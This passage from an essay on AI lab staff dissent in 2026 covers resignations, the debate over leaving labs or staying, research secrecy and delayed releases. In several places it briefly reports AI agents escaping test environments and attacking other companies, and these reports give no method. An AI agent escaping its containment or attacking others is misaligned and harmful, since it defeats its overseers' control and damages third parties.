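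The agreement of Coxon's colleagues is better evidence, at least of what people at the labs believed. Hubinger and Marks agreed in replies that made news, and Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Pachocki wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution", and two members of OpenAI's safety staff, speaking for themselves, said the labs should slow down.

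The companies' press offices were much more guarded. Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. Within days, though, Amodei told CBS in an interview that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). On 12 September he published his first essay on pacing and promised to admit embedded evaluators.

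Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing and tone of the announcement more than its contents. Amodei had signed the July letter, and his essay gave other reasons for slowing down. paddo notes that four chief executives backed the essay in a single news cycle, which suggests that some of the preparation had begun before Coxon resigned.

The episode also shows what kinds of dissent labs tolerate. Hubinger could publicly back Coxon while running one of Anthropic's most important safety teams. Staff who handle confidential evidence have less freedom. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers that autumn over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Companies need to protect some secrets, but if employees may share only their opinions, the public learns little about why they are worried.

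### Leaving a lab or staying to influence it

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio asked people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. In an open letter in Transformer, Bengio (2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He argued that:

- safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of getting the next model out
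- no company, and neither the United States nor China, is prepared to build advanced AI safely, so it is no defence to say that one's own side must get there first
- governments are not on track to regulate in time
- researchers can do useful work elsewhere, for example at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design

Bengio said he was not judging those who stay, and granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought they might be fooling themselves. He had spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He was also recruiting for LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. This gives him an interest in the outcome, but it also lets him offer people an actual alternative.

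In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) argues for staying in alignment jobs. The labs have plenty of talented applicants, so anyone who leaves will be replaced by someone equally able who doesn't care about extinction. A person who stays can influence decisions and direct research towards methods that might work on superintelligence. If they later resign over something important, people will listen. Halberstadt recommends publicly announcing one's red lines before taking the job.

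The argument that quitting changes little because an equally able person would do the same research also implies that staying adds little, unless the researcher chooses better projects than the replacement would or influences the company. New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October. According to a Chinese summary by Huxiu, a technology news site, staff complained that leaders listened carefully, promised to change and then did not act. People who quit are more likely than others to feel ignored, so these accounts probably understate how much influence staff have.

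A large group is much harder to replace than one person. When OpenAI's board lost trust in its chief executive, Sam Altman, and fired him in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He returned within days. No other staff action in this dispute has worked as quickly or as completely. But these employees had a job offer in hand and a financial interest in the company's success, whereas staff who wanted a slowdown would be asking their colleagues to give up money.

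One Anthropic employee who works on capabilities explained this difficulty in the discussion of *safety researchers should take public stance*. They regarded the acceleration caused by their work as a harm, but thought the value of giving Anthropic more influence outweighed it. They said they would probably quit if large numbers of people at other labs felt the same way, but did not believe they did. This applies the labs' argument about unilateral pauses to individual resignations. Employees could test it by signing a pledge to resign that would take effect only once enough people at several labs had signed.

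In November the blogger Scott Alexander argued more broadly against urging people to quit, a strategy he called "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to the summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander would prefer a global pause but doubts it will happen. In that case, survival may depend on the most careful companies using a lead over their rivals to make AI safe, and they will need staff who take alignment seriously. Persuading those people to leave would weaken this fallback plan.

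Mowshowitz accepts that people should prepare for a world without a pause. But he thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that public resignations clearly help raise the alarm. He also expects that a modest number of departures would not harm those preparations and might help them.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a more basic objection in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He thinks people should follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. Under Alexander's fallback plan, companies that consider themselves the good ones accelerate to stay ahead of the bad ones. Most labs and governments think they are the good ones, so if they all followed this rule, they would produce the race that everyone says they fear. Alexander could answer that some labs really are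 more careful than others, but each lab would still have to judge for itself whether it is one of them.

Benton left Anthropic without giving up his influence on the labs. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he says he is joining METR because he doubts that politicians will restrain AI while only the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. He wants companies to disclose how fast their capabilities are growing, report dangerous incidents and near-misses, and let outsiders check whether they meet minimum safety standards. Outside evaluators badly need people who know how a lab works, so a move like his probably does more for oversight than resigning silently or staying another year.

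The effect of researchers moving between labs is less certain. By 2025 Anthropic had hired at least half a dozen prominent researchers from OpenAI, some of whom had criticised their former employer's record on safety, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. The magazine presumed they would speak up if Anthropic tried to sidestep its own commitments. Anthropic weakened its most important commitment the following February, and Leike still worked there in July. He may have thought the change was right. But hiring critics does not guarantee that a company will keep its promises, and skilled researchers also help their new employer compete.

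### What labs publish and when they release

Several of Anthropic's founders had helped to speed up the field by publishing. At OpenAI, Amodei and Kaplan worked on scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size, and every lab could use the results. In March 2023, Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* said that Anthropic generally did not publish its work on capabilities, to avoid speeding up their advance. The company continued to publish safety research.

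Withholding research is one of the few practices that labs have justified explicitly by the danger of acceleration, but it also protects trade secrets. In March 2023 OpenAI left the model's size and training methods out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some of its papers to keep its competitive edge. Labs that disagree about safety have ended up with similar publication habits, probably mainly out of commercial interest. Secrecy also hides evidence of how fast a lab is moving, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

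Safety concerns also sometimes delay a release. In mid-February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team told Amodei that without the right safeguards, the model might help someone make a biological weapon. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the company's testers, who were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, met outside biosecurity experts in a hotel room. They offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours to keep the release on schedule. Amodei says he told them that "you will not do a good job" that way and that they should take longer.

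The tests took almost a week and showed that the model was less dangerous than the team had feared. Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful", since rivals were rushing out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. The most detailed part of the story is his own account, and a few days is a small sacrifice. Still, the staff raised a concern, the company already had a policy for handling it, and the chief executive chose the slower option when his testers had offered him a faster one.

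OpenAI made a larger sacrifice in September 2026. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) says the company delayed a model over safety concerns, while a Transformer headline of 29 September says it scrapped Astra 6.1 and should not have been the one to decide. After months of trouble with agents escaping from test environments, OpenAI had a strong reason to hold the model back whether or not anyone had accused it of recklessness.

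### How far conduct has changed

Some of these changes would be much easier to reverse than others.

| Change | What stops a lab from reversing it | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for some staff who report catastrophic risks | California law | Legislators imposed it |
| OpenAI's end to threats against leavers' equity | For most past leavers, its written assurance; for future ones, company policy | Bad publicity |
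| Pauses in training and the decision to hold back Astra 6.1 | Nothing | Agents had escaped and attacked other companies |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators and 14-day wait | Only its public promises | The July attack, and a chance to influence future laws |
| Secrecy about capabilities research | Nothing | Trade secrets |
| Support for Pacing the Frontier | Nothing, but it requires no action | A wish for predictable rules that bind rivals too |

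The dispute has changed what people at the labs can say more than how fast the labs build. In 2024, OpenAI's former employees risked losing most of their wealth if they criticised the company. Two years later, a senior Anthropic researcher could say publicly that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and the chief executive mostly agreed with the colleague who had quit over the lack of a plan.

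The work itself shows less sign of restraint. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents, but on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. This was a month after it endorsed the letter on pacing and two days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack. The investigations may have made later training safer, but each company decided when to end its pause, and no employee, regulator or rival could extend it.
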